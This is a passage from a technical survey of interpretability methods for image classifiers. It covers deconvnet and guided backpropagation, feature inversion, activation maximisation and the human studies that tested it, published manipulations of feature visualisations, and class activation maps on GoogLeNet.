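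Max pooling helps the deconvnet because it keeps the largest number in each neighbourhood. After a ReLU, inactive positions hold zeros, so a switch usually points to a position where the kernel responded. The switches therefore roughly replace the missing filter. However, pooling also discards positive responses that were not the largest, and Nie and colleagues suggest that this may cause the odd textures in deconvnet pictures.

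In a trained network, the kernels no longer point in all directions. Many first-layer kernels respond to edges, for example, so patches without edges activate few of them and fade from the picture. Later layers remove more patches, leaving a partial copy of the image, often with a clean outline of the main object and little background. The convolutional layers do this filtering, and they process the image in the same way whichever class we later choose to explain.

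The theory also has to explain why the fully connected layers do not make the picture depend on the class. Nie and colleagues looked at two units in the first fully connected layer of VGG-16 and found that their weights had very similar histograms. They concluded that tracing back from any unit in this layer would give nearly the same picture. This does not follow, because two units can have the same histogram with their weights arranged differently. All the units in a random network have roughly the same histogram, and their gradients are still noise. The conclusion may well be true, but it depends on the averaging effect of dropping negative signals, which the theory proves only for random weights.

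The evidence for trained networks is therefore mainly experimental. In the largest experiment, Nie and colleagues took 10,000 ImageNet photographs, chose two classes at random for each, and measured the distance between the pictures that each method produced for the two classes. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for the deconvnet or guided backpropagation, both in the trained VGG-16 and in a copy with random weights.

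The small distances are strong evidence against the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, since a picture that does not change with the class cannot distinguish between classes. The large distances are weaker evidence for the gradient, because noise alone can produce them. Gradient maps also differed greatly for a network with random weights, which has learned no classes.

In another test, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it still looked like a panda, but VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same, as one would expect if those methods copy the image. This is a poor result for methods meant to explain the label, although the main example is a single photograph.

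They also built partly trained networks by loading the trained weights from the first layer upwards and leaving the rest random. Each additional block of trained convolutional layers removed more of the background from the guided picture. Once the last block had trained weights, loading them into the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. In another version, they randomised only one layer. Randomising the first layer blurred the picture, randomising a middle layer left it clean but with much of the background, and randomising a layer in the last block had little visible effect. A method whose pictures barely depend on the weights of the final layers is unlikely to show how those layers determine the label. Randomising weights has since become a standard test of explanation methods.

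### Changing the starting activation

Nie and colleagues started each backward pass from a class score. Zeiler and Fergus started from a single activation in a convolutional layer, so the result for class scores does not by itself show that their pictures have the same fault. Mahendran and Vedaldi had already examined the single-activation case in 2016.

They noticed that the usual procedure gives the deconvnet two sources of information about a kernel: the activation from which the backward pass starts, and the photograph, which the researcher has chosen because it excites that kernel strongly. The photograph affects the backward pass through the switches and, for the gradient and guided backpropagation, also through the record of which ReLUs were active. A picture could therefore look typical of a kernel just because the photograph was typical of it.

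To separate the two, Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept the switches and ReLU record fixed. They then started the backward pass in turn from the most active unit, a randomly chosen unit, and a random mixture of all units, both at the last pooling layer and at the class scores. The pictures barely differed, especially those from the class scores.

Pictures from the pooling layer covered a smaller area than pictures from the class scores because a unit's receptive field limits how far its picture can extend. Mahendran and Vedaldi got pictures of similar extent with random kernel weights, so the extent reflects the network's architecture and not what the unit responds to.

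They also measured how much the fixed record reveals about the photograph by training a second network to rebuild the image from the first network's output and the record. The error was 36% lower with only the switches than with only the ReLU record, and 15% lower with both than with the switches alone. The record contains only positions and signs, not activation strengths, but this is enough to preserve an image's outlines.

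The pictures can still help find objects. Mahendran and Vedaldi used them to separate the main object from the background in 4,276 photographs, and measured the overlap with outlines people had drawn. On AlexNet, the gradient scored 57% and their version of guided backpropagation 56%, close to an earlier method that was trained with much more detailed annotations (57%). The deconvnet scored 48%, hardly better than a fixed blob (46%). The gradient and guided backpropagation can thus pick out the main object, but they highlight much the same object whichever class is chosen. On a photograph of a single dog, the picture for "dog" therefore looks like a good explanation, and the problem only becomes visible when the picture for "cat" highlights the dog too.

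### Is the gradient any better?

Mahendran and Vedaldi also criticise the plain gradient, while Nie and colleagues say that it does respond to the class, unlike deconvnet and guided backpropagation. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) cites Mahendran and Vedaldi's 2016 result as evidence that all three methods tend to be insensitive to class.

The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because Mahendran and Vedaldi judged by eye whether the same object stood out, whereas Nie and colleagues measured differences pixel by pixel. A gradient map can keep roughly the same bright area while its fine detail changes completely. *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods* later found guided backpropagation the least class-sensitive, with the gradient between it and Grad-CAM.

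### Why backward signals end up alike

*When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2019) offers another explanation of why class information is lost. It applies most directly to methods that divide a score among the units of each layer in turn and pass down only positive shares. Each layer's step amounts to multiplication by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long product of such matrices turns every starting signal into the same pattern, apart from its overall strength.

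The effect appears quickly even with two units per layer. Suppose that each unit in a layer receives twice its own signal plus the other unit's signal from the layer above. These are the results for two classes that start with completely different signals:

| Layers passed | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| 2 | 5, 4 | 4, 5 |
| 3 | 14, 13 | 13, 14 |

After three layers, the signals are almost the same. Negative entries can prevent this, because they allow one signal to cancel part of another.

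The proof does not cover the deconvnet or guided backpropagation. Both methods keep the negative weights in their kernels, and because they drop negative signals at each ReLU, the backward pass is no longer a simple product of matrices. Sixt and colleagues say these methods fail in a different way and refer to Nie and colleagues' theory. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and Navab (2020), in *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods*, also found experimentally that passing back only positive gradients makes the maps insensitive to the predicted output.

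Sixt and colleagues measured this effect on 200 ImageNet photographs. They started pairs of backward passes from random signals and compared the signals as they moved down the network, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two signals have the same pattern. The similarity reached at least 0.99 for every altered backward pass they tested, including the deconvnet and guided backpropagation, except DeepLIFT. DeepLIFT lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, and when the researchers removed this interaction, its signals became alike too.

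They then compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using an image similarity measure that is 1 for identical pictures. The methods whose signals had become alike scored very close to 1. The others, including the gradient multiplied by the image, scored between 0.4 and 0.8, so their maps changed with the class but still had a good deal in common.

Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why few people had noticed the problem. If a map looks unreasonable, people can always blame the network, since nobody knows what the correct map would be. And the usual test photographs contain only one class of object, so there is no object of another class for a class-sensitive map to mark.

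### What the pictures may still show

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) take a more favourable view in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. They argue that guided backpropagation and similar methods show which information from the image the network has used, and that people are wrong to read the pictures as scores of each pixel's importance.

Zheng and colleagues also extend the image-recovery theorem. The extended version requires the random kernels to point equally in all directions, but their lengths need not follow a Gaussian distribution. They tested this by giving VGG-16 three kinds of random weights. Weights spread evenly over directions recovered the image about as well as Gaussian weights, as predicted, while weights that favoured some directions did markedly worse.

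Replacing the upper layers' weights with random ones barely changed the pictures, but setting nearly all of those weights to zero removed much of their content. The pictures therefore depend on the upper layers having many varied weights, but not on the particular weights the network learned.

This finding counts against the favourable reading. If random weights in the upper layers give the same picture as trained ones, the picture cannot show how the trained upper layers used the information. It shows at most what passed through the layers below. Zheng and colleagues do have some evidence that the pictures are useful. They fed guided backpropagation pictures back into a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and compared its output with its output for the original photographs. When the two outputs were similar, the original prediction was more likely to be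 correct. The pictures may therefore help detect errors, but they still do not explain why the network chose one class over another.

### How much of the original deconvnet survives

The criticism is strongest when people use the deconvnet or guided backpropagation to explain a class score, which they still do. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), a study of a heart-rhythm disorder, defines a guided backpropagation map for each class score and describes it as measuring how relevant each part of the signal is to that score. Sarpong and Commey, however, use guided backpropagation as their example of how changing the backward rules can make a method fail basic checks.

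The theory of Nie and colleagues applies only partly to the original use, which starts from one activation. The proof for random networks does not require the starting point to be a class. A unit in a middle layer also receives its input through many weights, and if these are random, the same averaging returns the part of the photograph inside the unit's receptive field. But their argument about trained networks relies on the fully connected layers, and a backward pass that starts in a convolutional layer does not go through them.

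The 2016 experiment closes most of this gap for the upper convolutional layers, because it used a trained network and started from single units at the same layer as many of Zeiler and Fergus's pictures. Some doubt remains because Mahendran and Vedaldi compared the pictures only by eye, and their deconvnet pictures were less sharp than the originals. The difference in sharpness may be because Zeiler and Fergus used a modified AlexNet that Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain.

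In one of the original results, the pictures for a layer-5 map that detected grass also showed the grass. A method that merely copied the most prominent parts of each photograph should have shown the objects in the foreground instead, so the starting activation seems to have had some influence, at least in that network.

The criticism applies less to the lower layers. With a single layer, the picture is a copy of the kernel, so different kernels must give different pictures. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the lack of selectivity was greatest in the deepest layers. Zeiler and Fergus found aliasing in layer 2, and their repair of the network does not depend on whether layer-5 pictures can be trusted.

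The 2016 experiment suggests checking a picture from an upper layer by tracing a different kernel's activation at the same position in the same photograph. If the two pictures look alike, the pattern comes from the photograph and reveals little about either kernel.

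## Rebuilding an image from a whole layer, and whether such images help people

A deconvnet picture starts from one activation, and much of its detail comes from the switches that the photograph sets. Feature inversion starts from all of a layer's activations and uses nothing else about the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi were the first to apply it to modern convolutional networks, in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them* (2014). In their account, the deconvnet shows how the network arrives at certain outputs, while inversion shows what information about the image those outputs preserve.

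### Searching for an image that matches a layer

Let $\Phi(x)$ be the activations that an image $x$ produces at the chosen layer, and $\Phi_0$ the activations of the original photograph. Apart from a constant that rescales the pixels, the method looks for the image

$$x^* = \arg\min_x \; \frac{\lVert \Phi(x)-\Phi_0 \rVert^2}{\lVert \Phi_0 \rVert^2} + \lambda_\alpha \sum_i |x_i|^6 + \lambda_V \sum_{i,j} \left[(x_{i,j+1}-x_{i,j})^2 + (x_{i+1,j}-x_{i,j})^2\right]$$

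The first term is small when the new image produces nearly the same activations as the photograph. The second adds up the sixth powers of the pixels' differences from the average, which barely affects moderate values but heavily penalises extreme ones. The third penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, which reduces speckle but also softens real edges. Gradient descent starts from random noise and changes the pixels while the network's weights stay fixed.

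Suppose an image has only two pixels, measured as differences from mid-grey, and a layer records only the size of the jump between them. The pairs (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (99, 101) all give 2. The second term rules out the last pair, so the search ends near one of the other two, depending on the noise it started from. Either is a correct inversion, because the layer records the edge but not its direction.

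Mahendran and Vedaldi rebuilt 100 ImageNet photographs from each layer of a copy of AlexNet. The images rebuilt from all the convolutional layers were close to the original photographs, though those from later layers were blurrier. The images rebuilt from the fully connected layers showed parts of the original rearranged. For example, a photograph of a flamingo became several flamingos or pieces of flamingo at different positions and sizes.

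The reconstructions from the last layer, which holds the 1,000 class scores, looked least like the photographs but had the lowest error, at 8.5%. The error compares activations, not pixels, so a low value means only that the network produces similar activations for the two images.

Some of the blur comes from the method. Mahendran and Vedaldi made the smoothness penalty 100 times stronger for the last layers than for the first, partly because the results looked better. When they weakened the penalty, the activations still matched closely, but the images barely resembled natural ones. So much of the natural look of late-layer reconstructions comes from the penalty.

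### Training a second network to rebuild the image

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, replaced the search with a trained decoder. For each layer of AlexNet, they trained a separate network on the ImageNet training photographs to predict the original image from that layer's activations. Training minimised the squared difference between predicted and real pixels. The best prediction by this standard is the average of all the natural images that could have produced the activations, weighted by how likely each one is.

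In the two-pixel example, if both directions of the edge are equally common, the decoder returns 0 and 0, a flat grey patch. That patch wouldn't produce the right activation, but it has the smallest expected error. The blur in a decoder's picture therefore marks details that the activations don't determine. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributes the excessive smoothness of these pictures to the same averaging.

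| Part of AlexNet | Search | Trained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Early convolutional layers | Almost the photograph | Almost the photograph |
| Late convolutional layers | Recognisable but fuzzier | Similar to the photograph, without fine detail |
| Fully connected layers | Sharper parts, with colour and position lost | Blurry, with the right colours and rough positions |

The decoder's error roughly doubled between the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected one.

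The two methods' results seem to conflict on whether the fully connected layers keep colour and position. The decoder's result is better evidence because if it can recover an object's position in photographs it was not trained on, the activations must contain that information. The search may lose the information because small differences in activation encode it, and a search that allows small mismatches can miss those differences.

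However, a decoder can also fill in details missing from its input, using what it learned in training. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained decoders on older, hand-designed image descriptions computed from greyscale pictures, and the decoders often coloured grass and sky correctly. To examine colour in AlexNet, they changed the hue of a red apple to green and to blue. They could still recover the colour from the class scores, and a decoder relying only on the apples in its training images would not have produced a blue one.

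### Why a layer can keep information that the label does not depend on

Zhou and colleagues object that inversion shows what information a layer preserves but not its relative importance. The objective above supports this criticism because it includes neither a class score nor any weights from after the layer.

Suppose a layer passes on two numbers, 6 for a dog's shape and 4 for the greenness of the lawn, and the score for "dog" is 2 × 6 + 0 × 4 = 12. A good inversion must match both numbers, so it shows a dog on a green lawn, even though the greenness doesn't affect the score. The layer can still carry the greenness because training rewards the network for correct labels and doesn't require it to discard information that doesn't affect them.

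Dosovitskiy and Brox found a real case of this in AlexNet's last layer. They rebuilt the image from the 995 smallest class scores, with the top five set to zero, and then from the top five alone. The quality of the reconstructions depended mostly on the smaller scores. The label depends only on which score is largest, so most of what the decoder used had little to do with the label.

Changing the apple's hue, by contrast, affected the classification as well as the reconstruction, so the network did use colour for that photograph. The evidence comes from altering the input and watching the output, as with the grey square. The reconstruction alone would only have shown that the layer still held information about colour.

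*Towards Explanation of DNN-based Prediction with Guided Feature Inversion* (2018) tries to bring inversion closer to a direct explanation. It builds the matching image by applying a set of weights to the photograph, and these weights indicate where the object is.

### Images synthesised to excite one unit

A similar search can make a picture for a single unit. Instead of matching all of a layer's activations, it increases one of them:

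$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \left[a(x) - \lambda R(x)\right]$$

Here $a(x)$ is the activation of the unit and $R(x)$ is again a penalty on unnatural images. The unit can be a neuron, a whole feature map or a class score. Researchers call the method activation maximisation and its results feature visualisations. Alsallakh, Jourabloo and colleagues (2017) point out in *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* that the method needs no real photograph, unlike inversion and the deconvnet.

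| | What it starts from | What the picture shows |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvnet | A photograph and one activation | The pattern in that photograph behind the activation |
| Feature inversion | All of a layer's activations for a photograph | An image the layer treats as nearly the same |
| Activation maximisation | Random noise and a chosen unit | An image that strongly excites the unit |

All three give indirect explanations. Even an image synthesised for the "dog" class score shows only one input that would raise the score. It does not explain why the network labelled a particular photograph "dog".

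The method is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) applies it to features found by a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents a layer's activations as a set of features, only a few of which are active at once. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) uses synthesised images and feature inversion on vision transformers, a newer type of image network.

### Do synthesised images help people predict a unit's response?

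If a picture shows what a unit responds to, a person who has seen it should be able to predict which photographs will excite that unit. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, tested this on feature maps from Inception-V1 (also known as GoogLeNet). Participants saw nine images that strongly excited a feature map and nine that did the opposite, then chose which of two new photographs would excite it more. The example images were either synthesised or real photographs from ImageNet.

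In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly in 82% of trials with synthesised images and 92% with photographs, where guessing would give 50%. On correct trials, they answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. A second experiment with 23 participants found a larger gap, 72% against 91%. With only one strongly exciting example instead of 18 images, the scores were about 65% and 73%. People with experience of convolutional networks did no better than people without it, and participants did only slightly better on feature maps chosen for being easy to interpret than on randomly chosen ones.

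One could object that photographs have an unfair advantage when the question is also about photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want explanations of how networks respond to natural images, which is a good answer for most uses. A more serious limitation is that the two new photographs came from opposite extremes of the feature map's range, which made the task easier than predicting ordinary activations.

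This test did not address a better argument for synthesised images, which is that they might contain only the feature that causes a unit to respond. Photographs that contain dogs' eyes usually contain dogs' faces too, so it is hard to tell from them which of the two the unit responds to.

Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, tested this claim. They took a photograph that strongly excited a unit and made two copies, each with a 90-by-90-pixel square covered. In one copy the square was where it reduced the activation most, and in the other where it reduced it least. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the unit more. The study recruited 323 people online, and two of its authors also took the test. Each online participant saw only one kind of example image.

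| Examples shown | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Synthesised images | 68% |
| Photographs, blurred photographs or a mixture | 66–67% |
| None | 60% |

Synthesised images helped a little, but no more than the alternatives. People did better than chance even without examples, probably because the main object in a photograph is often what matters. Simply choosing the copy whose main object was less covered scored 63%. The two authors did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so a lack of effort or understanding is unlikely to explain the low scores.

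The result varied a lot between units, and a large fixed square can't separate an eye from the surrounding face very precisely. So the test may have missed some of the advantage that synthesised images are supposed to have. Still, it tested that claimed advantage directly and provided no evidence of it.

Both studies used one network and one method of synthesising images, and neither tested deconvnet pictures. Zeiler and Fergus showed their deconvnet pictures beside the nine photograph patches that activated each feature map most. The two studies raise the possibility that the patches alone would have helped viewers just as much, except for the map that detected grass.

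### Networks altered to show misleading images

In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues altered networks so that the synthesised images showed almost anything the researchers chose, while the networks classified photographs as before. Researchers have also altered networks to produce misleading heat maps, but the 2023 method depends on synthesised images not looking like photographs.

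Their first method adds a small circuit to Inception-V1. Suppose that unit $F$ responds to feathers and unit $D$ to doughnuts. An added classifier $E$ gives 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthesised image or noise. Three further units combine these signals:

$$B = \mathrm{ReLU}(D - kE), \qquad C = \mathrm{ReLU}(F - k(1-E)), \qquad A = B + C$$

With $k$ set to 100 for illustration, the circuit gives these results:

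| | Photo of feathers | Photo of a doughnut | Synthesised doughnut |
|---|---|---|---|
| $F$ | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| $D$ | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| $E$ | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| $B$ | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| $C$ | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| $A$ | 9 | 1 | 9 |

On photographs, $A$ behaves exactly like the feather unit. But a search for an image that excites $A$ starts from noise, where $E$ is 0, so only the doughnut unit influences the search, which produces an image of a doughnut.

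Geirhos and colleagues altered every unit in the last layer in this way. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the added classifier was right 99.5% of the time. With a variant of the circuit, they made the units' visualisations show the Mona Lisa. A second method, which needed no classifier, made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer of ResNet-50 nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

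An auditor could discover such additions by inspecting the network's structure. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, therefore changed only the weights. They retrained the network so that the search from noise would lead towards an image they had chosen, while its activations on real images changed little. In small networks, the search returned almost exact copies of the chosen image. In ResNet-50, it returned a Dalmatian's eyes and fur and the green of a tennis ball, but not the layout of the chosen image. Bareeva and colleagues also propose a defence that recovers what the unit really responds to.

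These attacks require access to the network, so they matter most when people must judge a model they did not train. They have little bearing on the deconvnet, which starts from a real photograph rather than searching from noise.

### The problem in ordinary networks

Because few people have a reason to tamper with their own network, Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered Inception-V1. They synthesised an image for each class and compared its activations, layer by layer, with those of photographs. They scaled similarity so that two photographs of the same class score 1 and two photographs of different classes score 0. The synthesised images scored near 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, photographs of cats were about as similar to synthesised cats as to photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third.

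The paper concludes that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. That conclusion is too broad for a test of one method on the last layer of one network. But the test does show that, even without any tampering, an image can excite the right class unit while activating earlier layers very differently from natural images.

They also proved that the most and least exciting images generally do not determine how a unit responds to other images. Suppose an image has two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white). One unit computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ and another computes $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. For both, the most exciting image is all white, with an activation of 1, and the least exciting is all black, with an activation of 0. But an image with the first pixel white and the second black gives 0.9 in the first unit and 0.1 in the second, a difference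 that cannot be predicted from the two extreme images.

The theorems concern what a person can be sure of for every possible unit. They are compatible with the 82% that Borowski and colleagues measured, because the units in a trained network may not be the difficult cases. The same reasoning applies to any explanation that relies on a unit's strongest responses, including Zeiler and Fergus's selection of the nine strongest activations.

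Geirhos and colleagues recommend using synthesised images to form ideas about a unit but not to confirm them. They also advise combining the images with real examples, but note that an attacker can manipulate the choice of real examples too.

### Making better images

*VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) tries to fix the images themselves. It adjusts an image until the activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those of real reference photographs, instead of pushing one activation as high as possible. For a class, the references are photographs of that class; for a unit inside the network, they are patches that strongly activate it. This discourages the repeated patterns of earlier methods, because real photographs seldom produce so many high activations in one feature map. For units inside the network, the method also gives less weight to irrelevant activations,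 such as those for grass when the unit detects a bird's beak.

Görgün and colleagues compared images made for ImageNet classes on ResNet-50. The first column below gives the share of the images that ResNet-50 assigned to the intended class, and the second gives the share that CLIP, a separate model that matches images with text, identified correctly. The Fourier method is the standard one, and the two human studies had tested it in an earlier network.

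| Method | ResNet-50 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Fourier | 21% | 7% |
| MACO | 29% | 13% |
| DeepInversion | 100% | 30% |
| VITAL | 99.9% | 67% |

CLIP identified 69% of real photographs, so the new images were almost as recognisable. In a study, 58 participants also rated the new images as better matches for the class names and described them more accurately without being told the class.

The low figures for the older methods suggest that their images are poor guides even to the units they were made for. The high figures for VITAL are harder to interpret, because an image built to share the statistics of dog photographs will tend to look like a dog even if it does not accurately show what the unit responds to. VITAL also needs real photographs to work from, and real photographs outperformed synthesised images in the test by Borowski and colleagues. The main user study compared VITAL with other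 synthesised images, so it does not show whether people learn anything from the new images that they would not learn from the reference photographs.

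## Class activation maps on GoogLeNet: splitting a class score over the image

A class activation map (CAM) includes the weights that connect each feature map to a class, which the deconvnet and feature inversion both leave out. In the earlier Afghan hound calculation, those weights determined whether the faces or the dog mattered more. Zhou and colleagues could include them because they used networks in which a single layer of weights links the last feature maps to the class scores.

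### Global average pooling

These networks rely on global average pooling, which replaces each feature map in the last convolutional layer with its average. Lin, Chen and Yan proposed it in *Network In Network* (2013) as a substitute for fully connected layers, which tend to overfit, doing well on the training images and worse on new ones. Averaging has no weights to learn. On CIFAR-10, their network had a test error of 11.6% with a fully connected layer, 10.9% when they also switched off random units during training, and 10.4% with global average pooling.

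Lin and colleagues' network has one feature map per class, and the average of the "dog" map is the score for "dog". They noted that one can read such a map as the network's confidence in the class at each position.

In *Going Deeper with Convolutions* (2014), Szegedy, Liu and colleagues introduced GoogLeNet, which has a linear layer after the averaging. This layer gives each of the 1,000 classes its own weight for each of the 1,024 final feature maps. They added it mainly to make the network easier to adapt to other sets of labels, but it also supplies the weights that CAM needs.

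### Exchanging the sums

Number the grid cells, and let $f_{k,i}$ be the activation of feature map $k$ at cell $i$ and $w_{c,k}$ the weight that links this map to class $c$. Zhou and colleagues write the pooling step as a plain sum, since dividing by the number of cells only changes the scale. They also set the constant added to each class score to zero, because it hardly affects classification. The class score is then

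$$S_c = \sum_k w_{c,k} \sum_i f_{k,i} = \sum_i \underbrace{\sum_k w_{c,k}\, f_{k,i}}_{M_{c,i}}$$

The middle expression sums each feature map over the image and then applies the weights, as the network does. The expression on the right applies the weights first and then sums over the image. Both orders give the same total, so the entries of the class activation map $M_c$ sum exactly to the class score.

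This works only if there is no nonlinear step, such as a ReLU, between the pooling and the score. Karjauv (2026), in *Rethinking Global Average Pooling*, replaced the linear layer of a ResNet-18 with three layers separated by ReLUs, and applied them to each grid cell separately. Classification accuracy hardly changed (70.5% before, 71.4% after), but the share of object cells whose top class was correct fell from 53% to 16%. Karjauv suggests that the new layers may depend on combinations of features that appear only after pooling.

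### A worked example

Suppose that the last layer has two feature maps on a grid of 2 by 2 cells:

$$f_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

Each adds up to 4. The weights for "dog" are 2 and −1, so its score is 2 × 4 − 1 × 4 = 4. The weights for "cat" are 0 and 0.5, so its score is 2. If these are the only classes, the softmax gives "dog" a probability of 88%. The map for "dog" is

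$$M_{\text{dog}} = 2f_1 - f_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 6 & -2 \\ 2 & -2 \end{pmatrix}$$

and its entries add up to 4. It seems to show that the left side of the image, especially the top left, is evidence for a dog and that the right side is evidence against one.

Now add 2 to the second feature map's weight for both classes:

| | Original weights | Shifted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weights for "dog" | 2, −1 | 2, 1 |
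| Weights for "cat" | 0, 0.5 | 0, 2.5 |
| Scores for "dog" and "cat" | 4 and 2 | 12 and 10 |
| Probability of "dog" | 88% | 88% |
| Dog map, top row | 6, −2 | 6, 2 |
| Dog map, bottom row | 2, −2 | 2, 2 |
| Dog map minus cat map, top row | 6, −3 | 6, −3 |
| Dog map minus cat map, bottom row | 2, −3 | 2, −3 |

Both scores rise by 8, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, because they depend only on the difference between the scores. The change adds equal amounts to both scores for any other image too, so the two versions of the network give identical probabilities for every image. However, the right column of the dog map has changed from evidence against a dog to evidence for one.

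### Reading one class's map alone

This ambiguity follows from the formula alone. Oh and Noh (2025) derive it for class activation maps in *Beyond Softmax*. In *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) give a more general version for gradients, in which one adds any function of the image to all the scores. They conclude that individual class scores are "meaningless on their own".

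Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, demonstrated the effect on VGG-19. To every class score they added ten times the sum of the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer. This left all the probabilities unchanged, but the heat maps from Grad-CAM, which generalises CAM by taking its weights from gradients, moved to the top left corner, whether the class was a football, a maze or a dog. Further training would not correct this, because the added term has no effect on the training loss.

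A positive entry in the dog map means that the cell raised the score for "dog", but the cell may have raised the score for "cat" even more. With the shifted weights, for example, each cell in the right column adds 2 to "dog" and 5 to "cat". Subtracting the cat map from the dog map shows which of the two classes each cell favoured, as in the last two rows of the table. The entries of this difference map add up to 2, the lead of "dog" over "cat", which is all the softmax uses.

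*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) also subtracts one class's weights from another's, but does so to show where similar classes differ. The ordinary maps for two blue birds, the blue grosbeak and the grandala, are nearly identical because the blue body raises both scores. After the subtraction, the map highlights the wings, where the two species differ. By default, however, *Finer-CAM* subtracts only 0.6 times the other class's weights, which would leave 40% of any shared shift in the map.

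It is less clear how much this matters in a network that nobody has tampered with. Many networks are trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Among equivalent versions of the last layer, it favours the one where each feature map's weights average zero across the classes. A map made with those weights compares the class with the average of all classes, which is a sensible comparison. In the example, "dog" would have the weights 1 and −0.75, so the right column would count against it. But weight decay is only one influence on training, so it does not guarantee this result.

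To remedy this, Oh and Noh keep the original output layer to choose the label and train a second one to make the maps. The second layer makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so a shift shared by all classes would change its predictions. With maps from this layer, the share of ImageNet photographs with both the right label and a well-placed box rose from 47.7% to 49.4% on ResNet-50, but stayed at 43.1% on VGG-16. These results do not show that shared shifts were distorting the original maps, since the second layer also had a different training objective. The new maps also explain the second layer's predictions, although the label still comes from the first.

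### Rebuilding GoogLeNet

GoogLeNet can produce class activation maps without alteration because it already ends with average pooling and a linear layer. But its last feature maps have only 7 by 7 cells, and Zhou and colleagues found that a finer grid located objects better. They removed the layers after the point where the grid is still 14 by 14, then added a convolutional layer with 1,024 kernels, global average pooling and a new output layer. They trained the resulting network further on ImageNet's 1.3 million images and called it GoogLeNet-GAP. They altered VGGnet and AlexNet similarly, also removing their fully connected layers.

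| Network | Top-5 classification error before | Top-5 classification error after | Top-5 localisation error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | 11.3% | 13.2% | 43.0% |
| VGGnet | 11.4% | 12.2% | 45.1% |
| AlexNet | 19.5% | 26.3% | 52.2% |
| AlexNet with two more convolutional layers | 19.5% | 20.9% | 49.5% |

These figures are for the validation images. Zhou and colleagues report that classification performance usually drops by 1–2%, which fits the rise in top-5 error for GoogLeNet and VGGnet. GoogLeNet's top-1 error rose by more, from 31.9% to 35.0%.

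The alteration also means that the maps explain GoogLeNet-GAP's scores rather than the original GoogLeNet's. The top-1 errors imply that the two networks give different labels for at least 3% of the validation images. This is less of a problem today, because many newer classifiers already end with global average pooling and a linear layer. Karjauv computed cell-by-cell scores for ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and three other pretrained networks without changing them.

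### Drawing the boxes

ImageNet's localisation task allows five guesses per photograph, each with a class and a box. A photograph counts as correct if at least one guess has the right class and a box whose overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover.

To turn a map into a box, Zhou and colleagues keep the parts of the map above 20% of its maximum, take the largest connected region and draw the smallest box around it. In the worked example, the threshold is 20% of 6, or 1.2. The original dog map produces a box around the left column, and the shifted one produces a box around the whole image, although the two networks output the same probabilities.

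GoogLeNet-GAP's localisation error of 43.0% includes the 13.2% of photographs for which the right class was not among the five guesses. When the right class was among them, the box was correct about two thirds of the time. CAM on the unaltered GoogLeNet had an error of 49.3%, only slightly lower than the 50.6% for gradient saliency maps on GoogLeNet. Most of CAM's advantage therefore appeared only with the altered network. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to the finer grid, but they also changed the layers and retrained the network at the same time.

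They also tried using each feature map's maximum instead of its average. They expected this to locate objects less well, because detecting more parts of an object raises the average, while detecting one part is enough to produce a high maximum. The localisation error was 45.3%, compared with 43.0% for averaging, which is consistent with their reasoning, though the difference is small.

On the test images, the results were:

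| Method | Trained with boxes? | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency map | No | 46.4% |
| GoogLeNet-GAP | No | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet-GAP with a box-selection heuristic | No | 37.1% |
| AlexNet | Yes | 34.2% |
| OverFeat | Yes | 29.9% |
| GoogLeNet | Yes | 26.7% |

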